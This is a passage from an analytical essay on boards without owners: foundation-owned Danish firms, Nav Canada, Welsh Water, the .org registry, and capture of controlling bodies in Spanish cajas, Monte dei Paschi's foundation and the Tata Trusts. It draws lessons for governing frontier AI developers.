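The other mechanism is psychological. Directors who meet as a separate body, under a charter written by a famous entrepreneur, may come to see themselves as his heirs. Hansmann and Thomsen call them "virtual owners", people who treat the company as their own although they cannot take its money. Hansmann and Thomsen think only this mechanism could explain why foundation-owned companies in general do as well as others, since any company can have independent directors. But they did not measure what directors felt, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

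#### How firm the finding is

The association between the index and profit is strong, but it comes almost entirely from differences between companies. Following each company as its score changes is a better test, and when Hansmann and Thomsen did this, the effect fell almost to zero. Scores hardly moved over the five years, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect. Still, some other quality of well-run companies could produce both high scores and high profits.

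Causation might also run in the other direction. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, and a foundation that owns a rich company can afford to buy a second one. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated scores for 1998. These predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. This is decent evidence against reverse causation, although they note that profit in a single year is a noisy measure.

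The evidence for the individual components of the index is weaker than the evidence for the total. Listed companies earned 10.6% and unlisted ones 4.2%, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for size, industry and the other components of the index. When Schröder and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies of similar size and industry, the listed ones earned about 3.4 points less than the private ones. It is therefore far from clear that a stock market listing helps. The evidence for keeping the two boards mostly separate is somewhat stronger, but still only borderline significant on its own.

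### Whether foundations deserve the credit

The studies are open to survivorship bias, because they can miss companies that failed or were sold. If a hundred founders had each given a company to a foundation in 1960, and sixty of the companies had failed or been sold by 2005, a researcher starting that year would find forty healthy companies and might conclude that foundations are excellent owners. Thomsen and Rose included only companies that stayed listed for four years. Hansmann and Thomsen chose companies by their size in 2006, so their sample left out any that had collapsed before then.

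The investor-owned companies in the comparison are also a selected group. Foreign buyers often acquire profitable Danish companies and delist them, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that this removes some of the best investor-owned companies and so makes foundation-owned companies look better by comparison. The opposite bias arises if foundations keep alive weak companies that other owners would have closed, because these lower the average for foundation-owned companies. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

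Founders also choose which companies to give away, and few would choose a failing one. Danish tax law probably strengthened this selection. Until 1987 a founder could give shares to a foundation free of inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes, an exemption worth most to owners of valuable companies. Hansmann and Thomsen answer that half of the foundations in their sample had been in control for more than five decades, and that any initial advantage should have faded by then. Schröder and Thomsen make the same argument and support it by comparing companies that foundations had controlled for more than 45 years with those they had controlled for less. They found better results in the group with longer foundation control. In the other group, the advantage in return on assets was not significant.

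This is less reassuring than it looks, because failed companies have had longer to drop out of the older group. Good results among foundations that have lasted half a century could mean that foundations improve companies, or that they have no effect and only strong companies last. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a list of every foundation that ever received a company, including those that sold or lost it.

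#### The weight of a few giants

Foundations controlled the three largest Danish companies by market value, Novo Nordisk, Maersk and Carlsberg, when Hansmann and Thomsen gathered their data. They account for much of the 70% figure and most of the model's fame. They have less effect on statistical studies, which usually count Novo Nordisk as one company among many. Thomsen and Rose removed two very large shipping companies from their sample and got the same basic result.

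*The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) notes that most earlier research covered only the largest foundation-owned companies. Hansmann and Thomsen cite work by Børsting and colleagues, who found that small ones tend to be less profitable than their competitors and large ones more profitable. According to *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023), size and research spending are associated with better performance in foundation-owned companies but not in others. The good average results may therefore apply more to a large pharmaceutical company than to a small manufacturer like Tarn.

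In the global data, too, a few companies with very high share prices probably explain much of the gap in Tobin's q. When Schröder and Thomsen repeated their analysis with a method that limits the effect of extreme values, the gap shrank from about 0.5 on average to 0.14 among highly valued companies and 0.07 among those with low valuations. The advantage in return on assets held up better, at about 1.5 percentage points.

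#### Danish law and norms

Conditions in Denmark may make it easier to trust directors with companies they don't own. The Danish business community is small, and 99% of the foundation directors in Hansmann and Thomsen's comparison were Danish, so a director who neglected a famous company would probably face criticism from peers. Danish foundations must also publish audited accounts that disclose deals with their own directors, and a state regulator can remove directors for gross violations.

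Hansmann and Thomsen object that foundation-owned companies within Denmark vary widely in profitability, so national norms cannot be the whole explanation. Norms could still be necessary, though. Schröder and Thomsen offer better evidence, because their sample covers more than 40 countries and the advantage does not depend on Denmark alone. They found the advantage more consistently in countries that protect shareholders well, which suggests that the law around a foundation matters.

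### Profit given up to avoid harm

These studies measure profit, market value, survival, debt, jobs and the turnover of managers. None of them measures whether a company gave up profit to avoid harming people outside it, and such a decision would count as a failure on the main measure. Suppose Tarn has assets of $100 million and earns $8 million a year, and Reece's cheaper reagent would add $2 million. If the foundation lets him use it, Tarn's return on assets rises from 8% to 10%. If the foundation stops him, the return stays at 8%, two points below that of a similar rival that made the switch, and a researcher would attribute the lower return to foundation ownership.

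The finding that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as others therefore doesn't show whether their boards turn down profitable but harmful business. The boards may never do so, they may do so too rarely to affect the averages, or the companies may be run well enough to make up the loss. The index doesn't show this either. It identifies boards that are good at getting profit out of a company, and a board could be good at that without caring what the company does to its neighbours.

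Environmental and social ratings come closest to showing whether foundation-owned companies give up profit to avoid harm. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a Bangkok business school's summary of a talk by Thomsen, reports that these companies tended to score better on such ratings. Thomsen also looked at carbon emissions, recycling and workplace injuries, and found that foundations with charitable purposes did better on the environment. These findings are useful because emissions and injuries are real harms, but a company can cut emissions because fuel is expensive or a regulator requires it. To show restraint, a study would have to find cases in which a company could have made more money by doing harm and chose not to. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* presents these companies as "a compelling blueprint for rethinking capitalism", which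 is more than the evidence can support.

Foundation charters are another reason not to expect much restraint of this kind. Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls a paint maker. It requires the board first to secure the company's continuation and development on a sound business basis, and then to support charitable causes from the profits. A board could follow that charter without considering whether the paint harms anyone.

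## Boards without owners in essential services

Researchers who study foundation-owned companies can measure profit but have little evidence on harm. Harm is easier to measure in essential services, because regulators count incidents such as aircraft flying too close together and sewage spilling into rivers. Three such services have run for more than twenty years under boards that answer to no shareholders: Canadian air traffic control, the water supply in most of Wales, and the registry of internet addresses that end in .org.

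### Canadian air traffic control

Until 1996 Transport Canada ran the country's air traffic control and paid for it mainly through a tax on airline tickets. The tax did not cover the costs, and by 1994 the system needed more than $200 million a year from general taxation, according to Wings' *Navigating Canada for 10 years*. Local politicians had blocked attempts to shrink it. Government spending cuts reduced funding for air traffic control along with other services, even though traffic was growing. Slow purchasing rules made things worse. The Air & Space Lawyer's *ATC privatization* (2017), co-written by a former in-house lawyer at the operator that replaced the department, describes radar installations that took six years and cost about C$18 million under the department, and six months and C$6 million afterwards.

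Canada's government first proposed a state-owned corporation to run air traffic control. Airlines objected that they should have some control over the spending if they were going to pay the full cost. Unions did not want an owner looking for profit, and ministers did not want to seem to be selling out to private interests. A nonprofit company without shares met all three concerns, and in November 1996 that company, Nav Canada, bought the system for C$1.5 billion. The Government of Canada's *Civil Air Navigation Services Commercialization Act* (1996) obliges it to serve all aircraft operators and gives it a monopoly. With a few exceptions, mainly for the military, nobody else may control air traffic without its written consent.

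#### How opposed interests share the board

Nav Canada has 15 directors, including the chief executive. Its *2025 Annual Information Form* (2025) lists who elects the other 14. The last column gives the interests each group could be expected to bring.

| Who elects them | Directors | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 4 | Low charges and few delays |
| Federal government | 3 | Safety and service to remote places |
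| Unions | 2 | Jobs, pay and manageable workloads |
| Business and private aviation | 1 | Affordable access for small aircraft |
| The board itself | 4 | None of the above, in principle |

A majority requires eight votes, and the airlines have four. If they wanted to cut safety staff to lower their charges, support from the unions and private aviation would give them only seven. Directors from the four outside groups can form a majority by themselves only if the airlines, the government and at least one other group agree. Otherwise, they have to persuade the chief executive or some of the directors the board itself chose.

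The groups also have limited power over the people they elect. Nav Canada's bylaws bar politicians, government employees, and employees or directors of its significant customers or suppliers from serving on its board. Eno Center for Transportation's *Governance of a Nonprofit ATC Provider* explains that directors owe their fiduciary duty to Nav Canada and cannot work for the group that nominates them. An airline can therefore help choose a director who understands airlines but cannot give her orders. The separation is incomplete. Of the four directors the airlines had elected by 2025, one had been a senior executive at Air Canada until 2023 and another had run Air Transat until 2022.

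This arrangement makes it hard for one group to take over, but it does not protect those without a seat on the board. Airports have no seat, and passengers have to hope that the airlines or the government will speak for them. Groups representing private aircraft owners turned down a seat at the start because they thought it would create a conflict of interest, and The Air & Space Lawyer suggests that this left them sidelined.

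A board with opposed interests can also make a mistake that suits all of them. Airlines save money if Nav Canada puts off replacing old equipment, and a government that dislikes complaints about fares may not object. In 2025 Nav Canada warned that many components of its systems were at or past the end of their design life, and that it had added to the problem by deferring capital spending. The pandemic probably accounts for some of the delay, but nobody on the board represents future airlines and passengers.

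#### Raising money without shareholders

Nav Canada cannot sell shares, so it borrows. In August 2025 it owed about C$2.15 billion in bonds and notes, which Moody's and S&P rated in their second-highest category. Lenders trust it because the law lets it set charges high enough to cover its costs, and airlines must pay those charges to fly through Canadian airspace.

Most of those costs stay the same when fewer aircraft fly. If traffic fell by 20% and costs did not change, Nav Canada would have to raise its charges by 25% to bring in the same money. An ordinary business that raised prices by a quarter in a slump would lose customers to its rivals, but Nav Canada has no rivals.

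The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Traffic Control* (2005), a study of five national air traffic providers, reports that the attacks of September 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 emptied Nav Canada's reserve fund and left it in deficit. The company cut costs and raised its charges. It had to consult the airlines but did not need their agreement, and the Canadian Transportation Agency rejected a group of operators' appeal against the charges. In 2020 Nav Canada raised its charges again, by an average of 29.5%, when airlines were short of money.

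The British provider, NATS, had a harder time after 2001. Its shareholders included the government and a group of airlines, but it had heavy debts and a regulator that capped its prices. By early 2002 it was close to insolvency, and it eventually needed new money from the government and private shareholders. Strong and Oster compared the Canadian, British and American systems in *Air Traffic Management under Stress* and found Nav Canada's stakeholder model the most flexible. Nav Canada was certainly more robust than NATS, but its freedom to raise prices probably mattered at least as much as how it chose its directors.

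That freedom is unusual for a monopoly. Cato Institute's *Commercializing Air Traffic Control* argued that Nav Canada needs no price regulator, because it has no reason to seek a profit and its customers have a major say in running it. Its pricing record mostly supports the argument. In 2025 its charges were on average 22.9% higher than in 1999, less than half the rise in consumer prices. IBM Center for The Business of Government credits some of its financial discipline to directors chosen by aircraft operators, who want a business case for each investment. Nav Canada therefore tends to take on smaller, less ambitious projects than the US government's provider, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

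#### Safety and delays

Transport Canada gave up running air traffic control but still regulates its safety. It audits Nav Canada and licenses the company's controllers, and the transport minister can order the company to maintain or increase a service on safety grounds. Nav Canada must report every case in which two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

For aircraft flying on instruments, the five-year average rate of such cases fell from 1.0 per 100,000 movements in 2002 to 0.47 in 2025. The rate of runway incursions involving air traffic services rose slightly, from 0.72 per 100,000 runway movements in late 2017 to 0.79 in 2025, though it was below its 2023 peak.

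Nav Canada's most visible failure has been staffing. Over one holiday weekend in 2025, more than 200 flights ran late at Vancouver, and airlines cancelled 23. Nav Canada then rehired more than 50 retired controllers and paid extra for high-demand shifts. Global News' *Canada’s airports saw record improvements in delays, NAV Canada says* (2026) reports that delayed flights at the four largest airports fell from 4,996 in the summer of 2025 to 769 a year later. The company was still about 170 controllers short in November, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026).

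It is hard to say how much of this record, good or bad, is due to the board. GAO concluded that safety had held steady or improved at all five providers it studied, three of which were wholly state-owned. It warned that before-and-after comparisons were generally not feasible, because the old government departments had not collected comparable data. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Traffic Inc* (2015) found no conclusive evidence that any ownership model was better or worse than the others. Some people in the industry told GAO that safety regulation had improved because the regulator no longer ran the service. If they were right, a state-owned corporation could have given Canada the same benefit.

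### Welsh Water

Welsh Water supplies water and treats sewage for about three million people. The government sold it to shareholders in 1989, along with the English water authorities. Its parent company, Hyder, bought an electricity business and borrowed heavily, then ran into trouble after a windfall tax and a cut in the prices it could charge for water. The electricity group that took over Hyder in 2000 wanted the power network and had little interest in the water business. In 2001 a new company called Glas Cymru bought Welsh Water for £1 and took on about £1.85 billion of debt, which it refinanced by selling bonds.

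Glas Cymru's parent company is limited by guarantee and has no share capital, as Endole's *Glas Cymru Holdings Cyfyngedig* records. Its few dozen members receive no dividends. They vote on the appointment of directors and can remove them. But the board appoints the members, on the advice of a selection panel, so the directors help choose the people who are supposed to hold them to account. Customers, anglers and the Welsh Government have no seats to fill. This makes the board closer to a self-perpetuating one than to Nav Canada's, which mixes opposed groups.

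Glas Cymru therefore relies more on outside regulators. Ofwat limits what water companies in England and Wales can charge, usually for five years at a time, and sets targets for leaks, flooding and supply interruptions. Natural Resources Wales polices pollution, as the Environment Agency does in England. Because Ofwat treats Welsh Water much as it treats shareholder-owned companies, comparisons between them are unusually fair.

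#### Debt and bills

Water companies report their debt as a percentage of the value that Ofwat assigns to their networks, a ratio called gearing. Welsh Water's gearing was over 90% in 2001. By March 2026 it was 61%, according to The Water Report, because for years the company had kept surpluses that a shareholder-owned company could have paid out as dividends. Affinity Water, an English supplier that does not treat sewage, reported gearing of 69.1% in its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025/26* (2026), down from 77.5% a year earlier. Thames Water, the largest English water company, had gearing above 80% in 2024, when its shareholders refused to put in more money and it came close to collapse.

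The best evidence for the Welsh model is that a board with no shareholders to pay took over a company financed almost entirely by debt and gradually made its finances safer. But the board also can't raise money from shareholders when the company runs short. In 2025–26, Welsh Water lost £49 million after tax and invested £617 million in its network, well under a fifth of the more than £4 billion it plans to spend over five years. It has also announced up to 500 job cuts.

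Customers have seen little difference in their bills, partly because new pipes cost much the same whoever owns them. Welsh Water's bills rose by an average of 27% in 2025, compared with about 26% across England and Wales. They remain above the average, partly because the company serves a thinly populated area with a long coastline.

#### Pollution and misreporting

Welsh Water's environmental record is no better than that of a typical English company. Natural Resources Wales gave it two stars out of four for 2024, its third year in a row at that level. For the same year, the Environment Agency gave two stars to seven of the nine large English companies, one star to Thames, and four to Severn Trent, which is listed on the stock exchange and pays dividends.

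In its review of 2024–25, Ofwat told Welsh Water to do more to prevent supply interruptions and to keep reducing leaks. Welsh Water has published a plan for the areas where it is missing the targets it agreed with Ofwat.

The company has also failed to report honestly, although having no shareholders to impress should make that easier. In 2024 Ofwat found that Welsh Water had misled customers and the regulator about how much water it lost through leaks and how much its customers used. The company agreed to a £40 million package for customers. A year later a court fined it £1.35 million for more than 800 breaches of its duty to monitor the wastewater it discharges. Managers without shareholders still have targets, bonuses and reputations to protect, and Glas Cymru's board did not stop the problem early.

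Penalties may also deter a company without owners less. When Ofwat penalises an English water company, its shareholders should bear the loss, and they can replace the managers responsible. Welsh Water has no shareholders, so it pays penalties from reserves that it could have used to repair pipes or lower bills, and its customers may end up paying for part of their own compensation. Ofwat can still embarrass the directors or object to their bonuses.

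Outside supervision is changing. The UK government has decided to abolish Ofwat, and the Welsh Government (2026) consulted until April on how to govern water in Wales.

### The nonprofit that agreed to sell .org

A registry keeps the master list of internet addresses with a particular ending and charges a yearly fee for each one. In 2001 VeriSign, the registry for .com, .net and .org, agreed to give up .org as part of a deal with ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system. ICANN held a competition to find an operator that would suit the charities and community groups that used .org. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, won and set up another nonprofit, Public Interest Registry, to run .org.

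The Internet Society appointed the registry's directors and received its surplus, which was around $50 million a year by 2018. The registry needed no shareholders and little capital, because its fees more than covered its costs. It grew from fewer than three million addresses to more than ten million, with no notable technical failures on record. No public agency regulated its prices, but its contract with ICANN limited increases to 10% a year until ICANN removed the cap in June 2019.

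Five months later, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help pay for its own purchase.

The Internet Society's directors were not enriching themselves. The price equaled about 23 years of the registry's surplus, and they argued that a large, diversified endowment would support their work more reliably than income from a single business. Economists criticize industrial foundations that hold all their wealth in one company for the same reason. But the directors were serving the good of the internet in general, while the people who stood to lose were the owners of .org addresses. A charity that leaves .org has to change its website and email addresses and risks losing donors who can't find it. Ethos offered to limit fee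 increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have allowed fees to more than double.

If the Tarn Foundation's charter commits it to clean water in general, its board could sell Tarn to the highest bidder, spend the proceeds on wells and claim to have followed the charter. The utilities that depend on Tarn's test kits would then rely on a company whose new owner wanted to recover what it paid. Only a charter that mentions the kits, or an outsider with the right to block the sale, would protect the utilities.

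ICANN's contract with the .org registry let it block a change of control, but only on reasonable grounds. Hundreds of nonprofits campaigned against the registry's sale but had no vote on it. On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, whose office supervises ICANN as a charity, urged it to refuse consent. ICANN refused two weeks later. It objected to the debt involved and to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would have to serve its investors, and it saw no adequate plan to protect .org's users. The registry is still a nonprofit under the Internet Society.

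Nobody can know whether ICANN would have blocked the sale without the attorney general's letter. It had spent months asking for information and had postponed its decision more than once. The controlling body had chosen to sell, and ICANN, an outsider, stopped the sale by using its contractual right to withhold consent. Like the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company's veto, that right could block a sale but could not prevent gradual neglect.

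### Conditions that AI developers do not share

These three enterprises work under conditions that make control by an ownerless board easier. A frontier AI developer has few of them.

| | Nav Canada | Welsh Water | .org registry | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Changes over years or decades | Pipes that last for decades | A database with a fixed task | New models within months |
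| Customers | Airlines with no alternative | Households with no alternative | Address owners who find it costly to leave | Users who can switch to rivals |
| Revenue | Charges set to cover costs | Bills within Ofwat's limits | Yearly fees | Fast-growing and hard to predict |
| Main source of money | Charges and bonds | Bills and bonds | Fees | Mostly investors who want a share of the growth |
| Outside control | Safety regulator and appeals over charges | Price and pollution regulators | ICANN's contract | New and incomplete |

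Debt suits a predictable business because a lender receives the same interest however well the borrower does. Nav Canada's bondholders don't need seats on its board because airlines are certain to go on paying. Suppose instead that Tarn wants a loan to develop a new sensor, with a 40% chance that the project fails and the lender gets nothing back. A lender who could safely earn 5% elsewhere would have to charge 75% interest to do as well on average, since 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05. Tarn could hardly promise that. It could sell shares instead, because shareholders accept the risk of losing everything for the chance of a large gain if the sensor works. AI developers raise much of their money from investors of this kind, who usually want some control in return.

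A board whose customers have no alternative can also delay a project without losing them. If Nav Canada spends an extra year testing new software, airlines may complain, but they cannot switch to another air traffic control provider. An AI developer that delays a model for a year will probably lose customers and staff to competitors, and the delay may do little for the public if a rival releases something similar in the meantime. A body that controls an AI developer would have to be willing to accept those losses, a choice the directors of the three essential services have rarely faced.

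The slower pace of technology also makes their work easier to check. Aviation has an agreed minimum distance between aircraft, so Nav Canada and its regulator can both count the times two aircraft came too close. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, but they have no comparable measure that a board could use to judge whether this year's models are twice as safe as last year's.

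An AI developer's board would also be harder to fill with directors who represent opposed interests. Nav Canada could give seats to airlines, unions and aircraft operators because these groups already had organisations and knew the business. Many people whom AI might harm have no organisation to choose a director for them, and some don't yet know they are affected. A government could appoint directors on their behalf, but it may also want to use the developer's models for its own economic or military purposes.

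The European Union's AI Act gives officials powers over the most capable general-purpose models, but no agency supervises an AI developer's daily work as closely as Transport Canada supervises Nav Canada's. Even established regulators can struggle to keep staff who understand the technology. GAO found that so many of Transport Canada's safety staff moved to Nav Canada when it took over in 1996 that the regulator could not complete inspections on time for the first six months. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with companies that can pay far more than the civil service.

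## How controlling bodies are captured

A controlling body is captured when in practice it serves managers, a family, politicians, investors or its own members instead of its purpose. The Internet Society's directors may have misjudged their purpose when they agreed to sell .org, but that is different from serving someone else.

A controlling body has been captured if it repeatedly chooses somebody's private interest over its purpose, and would have decided differently had that interest been different. The useful evidence comes from decisions in which the two conflict. A single decision that suits the body's managers can't establish capture, because a body faithful to its purpose will sometimes make one.

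### Capture and other explanations for a bad decision

Suppose Reece asks the Tarn Foundation to accept his cheaper reagent and its board agrees. The board may not understand the test data. If so, it is incompetent, and some of its mistakes should help Reece while others annoy him. Or the members may understand the data and think it is worth missing some low readings to reach many more towns with a cheaper kit. That is an honest disagreement about the charter, and new evidence could change their minds.

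Reece may also have persuaded them with a good argument, or the utilities may have lobbied for lower prices. Such influence is legitimate if it is open and the board remains free to refuse. Airlines elect four of Nav Canada's directors so that the board takes their interests into account. But if three of the foundation's five members hope for paid seats on Tarn's own board, and none of the three has voted against Reece since he hinted at them, capture is the most likely explanation.

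These explanations overlap in practice. Someone who wants a docile board may fill it with people who know little about the business, so incompetence can result from capture. Captured members may also sincerely believe the reasons they give, because people who have been friends with Reece for ten years tend to be persuaded by him.

### How outsiders and managers gain influence

The surest way to capture a controlling body is to control who is appointed to it, because whoever picks the members has less need to persuade them afterwards. An outsider, such as a mayor, may hold that power, or the body's own members may. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which makes it harder for the company's managers to pick trustees but would also help a faction that won a majority to keep it.

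Managers can also capture a controlling body gradually by limiting the information it receives. A foundation that sees only the figures managers send cannot object to what they leave out. Trustees of the charities that control India's Tata Group have alleged that its holding company kept information from them, according to Forbes India's *Leadership's changing tunes at Tata Trusts*. The company replied that it had to give information about its listed businesses to all shareholders at the same time. Even if that is right, the trustees still know less than the managers they oversee.

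Fees, travel and well-paid directorships can make board members compliant, and Hershey's trustees have faced complaints about their pay. A less obvious perk is the chance to give money away. A foundation member who opens a new clinic gains status in the town without taking anything for himself. Social ties can also encourage compliance. In a small business community like Denmark's, fear of criticism may keep a director diligent, but she may also be reluctant to dismiss a neighbour.

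A controlling body may depend on the company for its income, office or staff. If Tarn's dividends pay for all the foundation's grants, the foundation's board has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Reece, but also a reason to demand larger dividends than Tarn can afford. VoxEU's *AQR results and Italian bank governance* reports that Intesa and UniCredit, two large Italian banks in which foundations held stakes, paid dividends in 2013 despite significant losses.

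### Politicians in Spain's savings banks

Spain's savings banks, the cajas, had no shareholders. In place of a shareholders' meeting, each had an extended board with seats for local and regional governments, founders, employees and depositors. On paper, this mix of interests resembled Nav Canada's. The cajas grew to half of the Spanish financial system and lent heavily to property developers. According to Santos (2014), the property bubble hid both the bad loans and the flaws in how the cajas were run, because so few borrowers defaulted between 1998 and 2007.

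After the crash, some cajas had far more bad loans than others. In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, Cuñat and Garicano (2010) asked whether politics or a lack of expertise explained the difference. They used websites, press reports and business databases to trace the careers of everyone who had chaired each caja since 2001. They recorded whether each chairman had postgraduate education, had banking experience or had held public office, and averaged these measures for each caja, weighted by time served. They then compared the averages with the share of loans that had gone bad by July 2009, across 37 cajas and adjusting for size.

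| Chairman's background | Difference in bad loans, as a share of all loans |
|---|---|
| No postgraduate education | 0.96 points higher |
| No banking experience | 1.24 points higher |
| Had held public office | 0.82 points higher |
| All three | 3.0 points higher |

The average caja had about 4% bad loans, so one whose chairman had all three characteristics would be expected to have about 7%. The result for public office is the weakest, since it was only borderline significant and fell by almost half when the calculation left out education and experience.

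Board makeup had a less clear effect. At most cajas, politicians held more seats than governments had the right to fill, because they often occupied seats meant for depositors, employees or founders. Across all the cajas, the share of politicians on a board had no clear relationship with bad loans. But the three Basque cajas had some of the most political boards in Spain and lent cautiously. Once Cuñat and Garicano adjusted for those three, cajas with more politicians on their boards had more bad loans.

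They concluded that the cajas' problem was a lack of professional skill and not politics, but the two can overlap. A party that makes a loyal politician chairman of a bank as a retirement job is serving itself, even if the damage comes from his ignorance of banking. But a political past does not prove capture or incompetence. The chairman of Unicaja, in Andalusia, had been a deputy minister of economics and held a doctorate in the subject, and only 2.9% of its loans had gone bad. At nearby CajaSur, whose last three chairmen were Catholic priests trained in theology, the figure was 7.8%.

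The study cannot prove that chairmen caused the losses. It also excludes one of the worst cases, Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which reported 17.3% bad loans after the Bank of Spain took it over, under what Cuñat and Garicano believed were different accounting standards. Including it would have linked politicians in supposedly nonpolitical seats to more bad loans, but the result for postgraduate education would no longer have been statistically significant.

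### The foundation that would not let go of its bank

The evidence of political capture is stronger in Siena, home of the bank Monte dei Paschi. In the 1990s, Italy turned its publicly owned banks into companies and gave the shares to foundations, which were to spend the dividends on local causes. The city named eight of the 16 members of the Siena foundation's governing body, the province named five, and the region, the university and the archdiocese named one each. Il Foglio's *The pastures of Siena* (2026) describes how rival parties divided the important posts among themselves. A socialist was mayor, a communist led the province, Christian Democrats ran the bank, and every party was represented in the foundation.

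Siena's banking foundation could have paid for good works without controlling a bank. A 1998 law required Italy's banking foundations to give up control of their banks within a few years, but according to Menasci (2019), Siena's used legal devices to comply formally while keeping control.

Keeping control became expensive after the bank agreed to buy a rival, Antonveneta, for €9 billion in cash just before the financial crisis. The foundation put €490 million into a complex convertible bond to strengthen the bank, paid for it through derivatives, and later recorded a €376 million loss on the investment. When the bank needed more capital in 2011, the foundation borrowed to buy its share of the new stock. Reuters' *Top Monte Paschi investor piled on debt under Treasury's eye* reported that the foundation won permission to exceed the legal debt limit of 20% of net assets. Over four years the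 foundation put €4.5 billion, about 90% of its assets, into the bank and received €165 million in dividends, less than 1% a year.

The foundation had some excuse. A source close to it told Reuters that Italy's Treasury had pressed foundations to support weak banks, and that the 2011 share sale might have failed without the foundation's money. But Reuters also found that the foundation wanted to keep control of the bank, a major source of political and economic power in the area. As a charity with nearly all its wealth in one troubled bank, the foundation had strong reason to sell, but the politicians who ran it had good reason to keep the shares. Capture explains what happened better than bad luck does, because for more than a decade the foundation did what suited the politicians, even when that meant going into debt.

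The Monte Paschi foundation's creditors eventually forced it to sell shares in the bank. In 2012 the foundation cut its stake from nearly half of the bank to just under 35%. To ensure its own survival, it then considered going below 33.5%, the level that let it veto mergers, according to Ognibene and MacKenzie's *Monte Paschi foundation considering partial stake sale*. In December 2013 it was still trying to delay a share issue from January to May, although the bank's chairman warned that the state might have to take over the bank, according to ANSA's *MPS on brink of govt takeover says chairman* (2013). By the end of March 2014 the foundation held 5.5% of the bank, according to ANSA (2014).

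Fondazione MPS later decided to sue the administrators who had supported the Antonveneta purchase, as it announced in *Approved the action for liability on Antonveneta vicissitude*. The state rescued the bank in 2017. By 2021 the foundation had no stake left, according to Reuters' *Fondazione MPS does not expect to play bigger role* (2021). The foundation had about €544 million in assets in 2020, roughly a tenth of what Reuters' earlier figures imply it once had.

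Siena was an extreme case of a common arrangement. FIRSTonline's *Il Fondo monetario boccia banche popolari e fondazioni italiane* cites research that found that local politicians held 60% of the seats at the Siena foundation and 55% at Cariplo, a large foundation in Milan. According to VoxEU, banks majority-owned by foundations set aside less money against bad loans than other Italian banks.

### Factions in the Tata Trusts

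A group of charities called the Tata Trusts owns about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's largest conglomerate. Ratan Tata, a member of the founding family, led Tata Sons until 2012 and the trusts until his death in 2024. In October 2016, the Tata Sons board removed his successor, Cyrus Mistry, and brought Ratan Tata back as interim chairman.

Two companies owned by Mistry's family, which held 18.4% of Tata Sons, sued. They claimed that the directors had become "mere puppets" of Ratan Tata and the trustees, and that emotion and ego had driven business decisions (Supreme Court of India, *Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors*, 2021). An appeal tribunal ordered Mistry's reinstatement in 2019. The Supreme Court set that order aside in 2021 (Gaur, *Chronicles of Tata-Mistry*, 2021).

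Mistry's removal is not by itself evidence of capture, because a majority owner may have good reasons to want a new chairman. The trusts' decision-making is more revealing. *What's cooking at Tata Trusts* (The New Indian Express, 2025) reports that every decision under Ratan Tata was unanimous, although he had no veto. An outsider could not have told whether the trustees agreed with him every time or deferred to him.

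#### From one vote to a deadlock

The trustees of the Tata Trusts stopped deciding unanimously within a year of Noel Tata becoming chairman. In September 2025 four trustees outvoted him and a vice-chairman, Venu Srinivasan, and refused another trustee, Vijay Singh, a further term on the Tata Sons board. Some of the four wanted the seat to go to Mehli Mistry, who was one of them, but Noel Tata and Srinivasan blocked him. In October those two and Singh opposed renewing Mistry's term as a trustee, and he lost his place in the two main trusts, according to Mint's *Tata Group's November test* (2026).

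The alliances changed in April 2026, when Srinivasan and Singh publicly backed listing Tata Sons on the stock market, as India's central bank requires. Noel Tata wanted the company to stay private. By October, he had four of the six trustees of the largest trust, Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, on his side, including his son, as Mint reported in *Noel, three SDTT trustees slam Venu, Vijay over listing 'epiphanies'* (2026).

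Srinivasan had meanwhile complained to Maharashtra's charity regulator about the second-largest trust, Sir Ratan Tata Trust. Three of its five trustees were permanent, and a new state law capped permanent trustees at a quarter of the board unless a trust's deed provided for them. The trusts argued that the cap did not apply to earlier appointments, but in May the regulator barred Sir Ratan Tata Trust from doing any business. Hindustan Times' *State regulator didn’t propose the rule that froze Tata Trust board* (2026) found that the state government had introduced the cap without a proposal from the regulator and would not explain how the cap was drafted.

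On September 17 the Tata Sons board gave its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, another five-year term, and on November 30 it approved a plan to list the company. Of the Tata trusts' two representatives on the board, Noel Tata opposed both decisions and Srinivasan supported them. According to Business Standard's *Maharashtra Public Trusts Act enters Tata Trusts versus Tata Sons battle* (2026), the trusts argue that such decisions need a majority of their representatives, and that one out of two is not a majority. Tata Sons argues that its chairman can break the tie with a casting vote, as Chandrasekaran did.

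Shareholders still have to approve both decisions, but they have been unable to meet because the trust is frozen. That trust and its smaller affiliates have 27.39% of the votes. Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and its affiliates have 37.91%, or 52% of the remaining 72.61%, so they could reject Chandrasekaran's reappointment on their own. Mint's *Tata Sons board backs Chandrasekaran’s extension* reached the same conclusion. The dispute was still unresolved as of early December 2026. The Bombay High Court had let the November board meeting go ahead but made the board's decisions subject to a final ruling, and the next hearing was set for January 21, 2027.

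#### Whether anyone has captured the trusts

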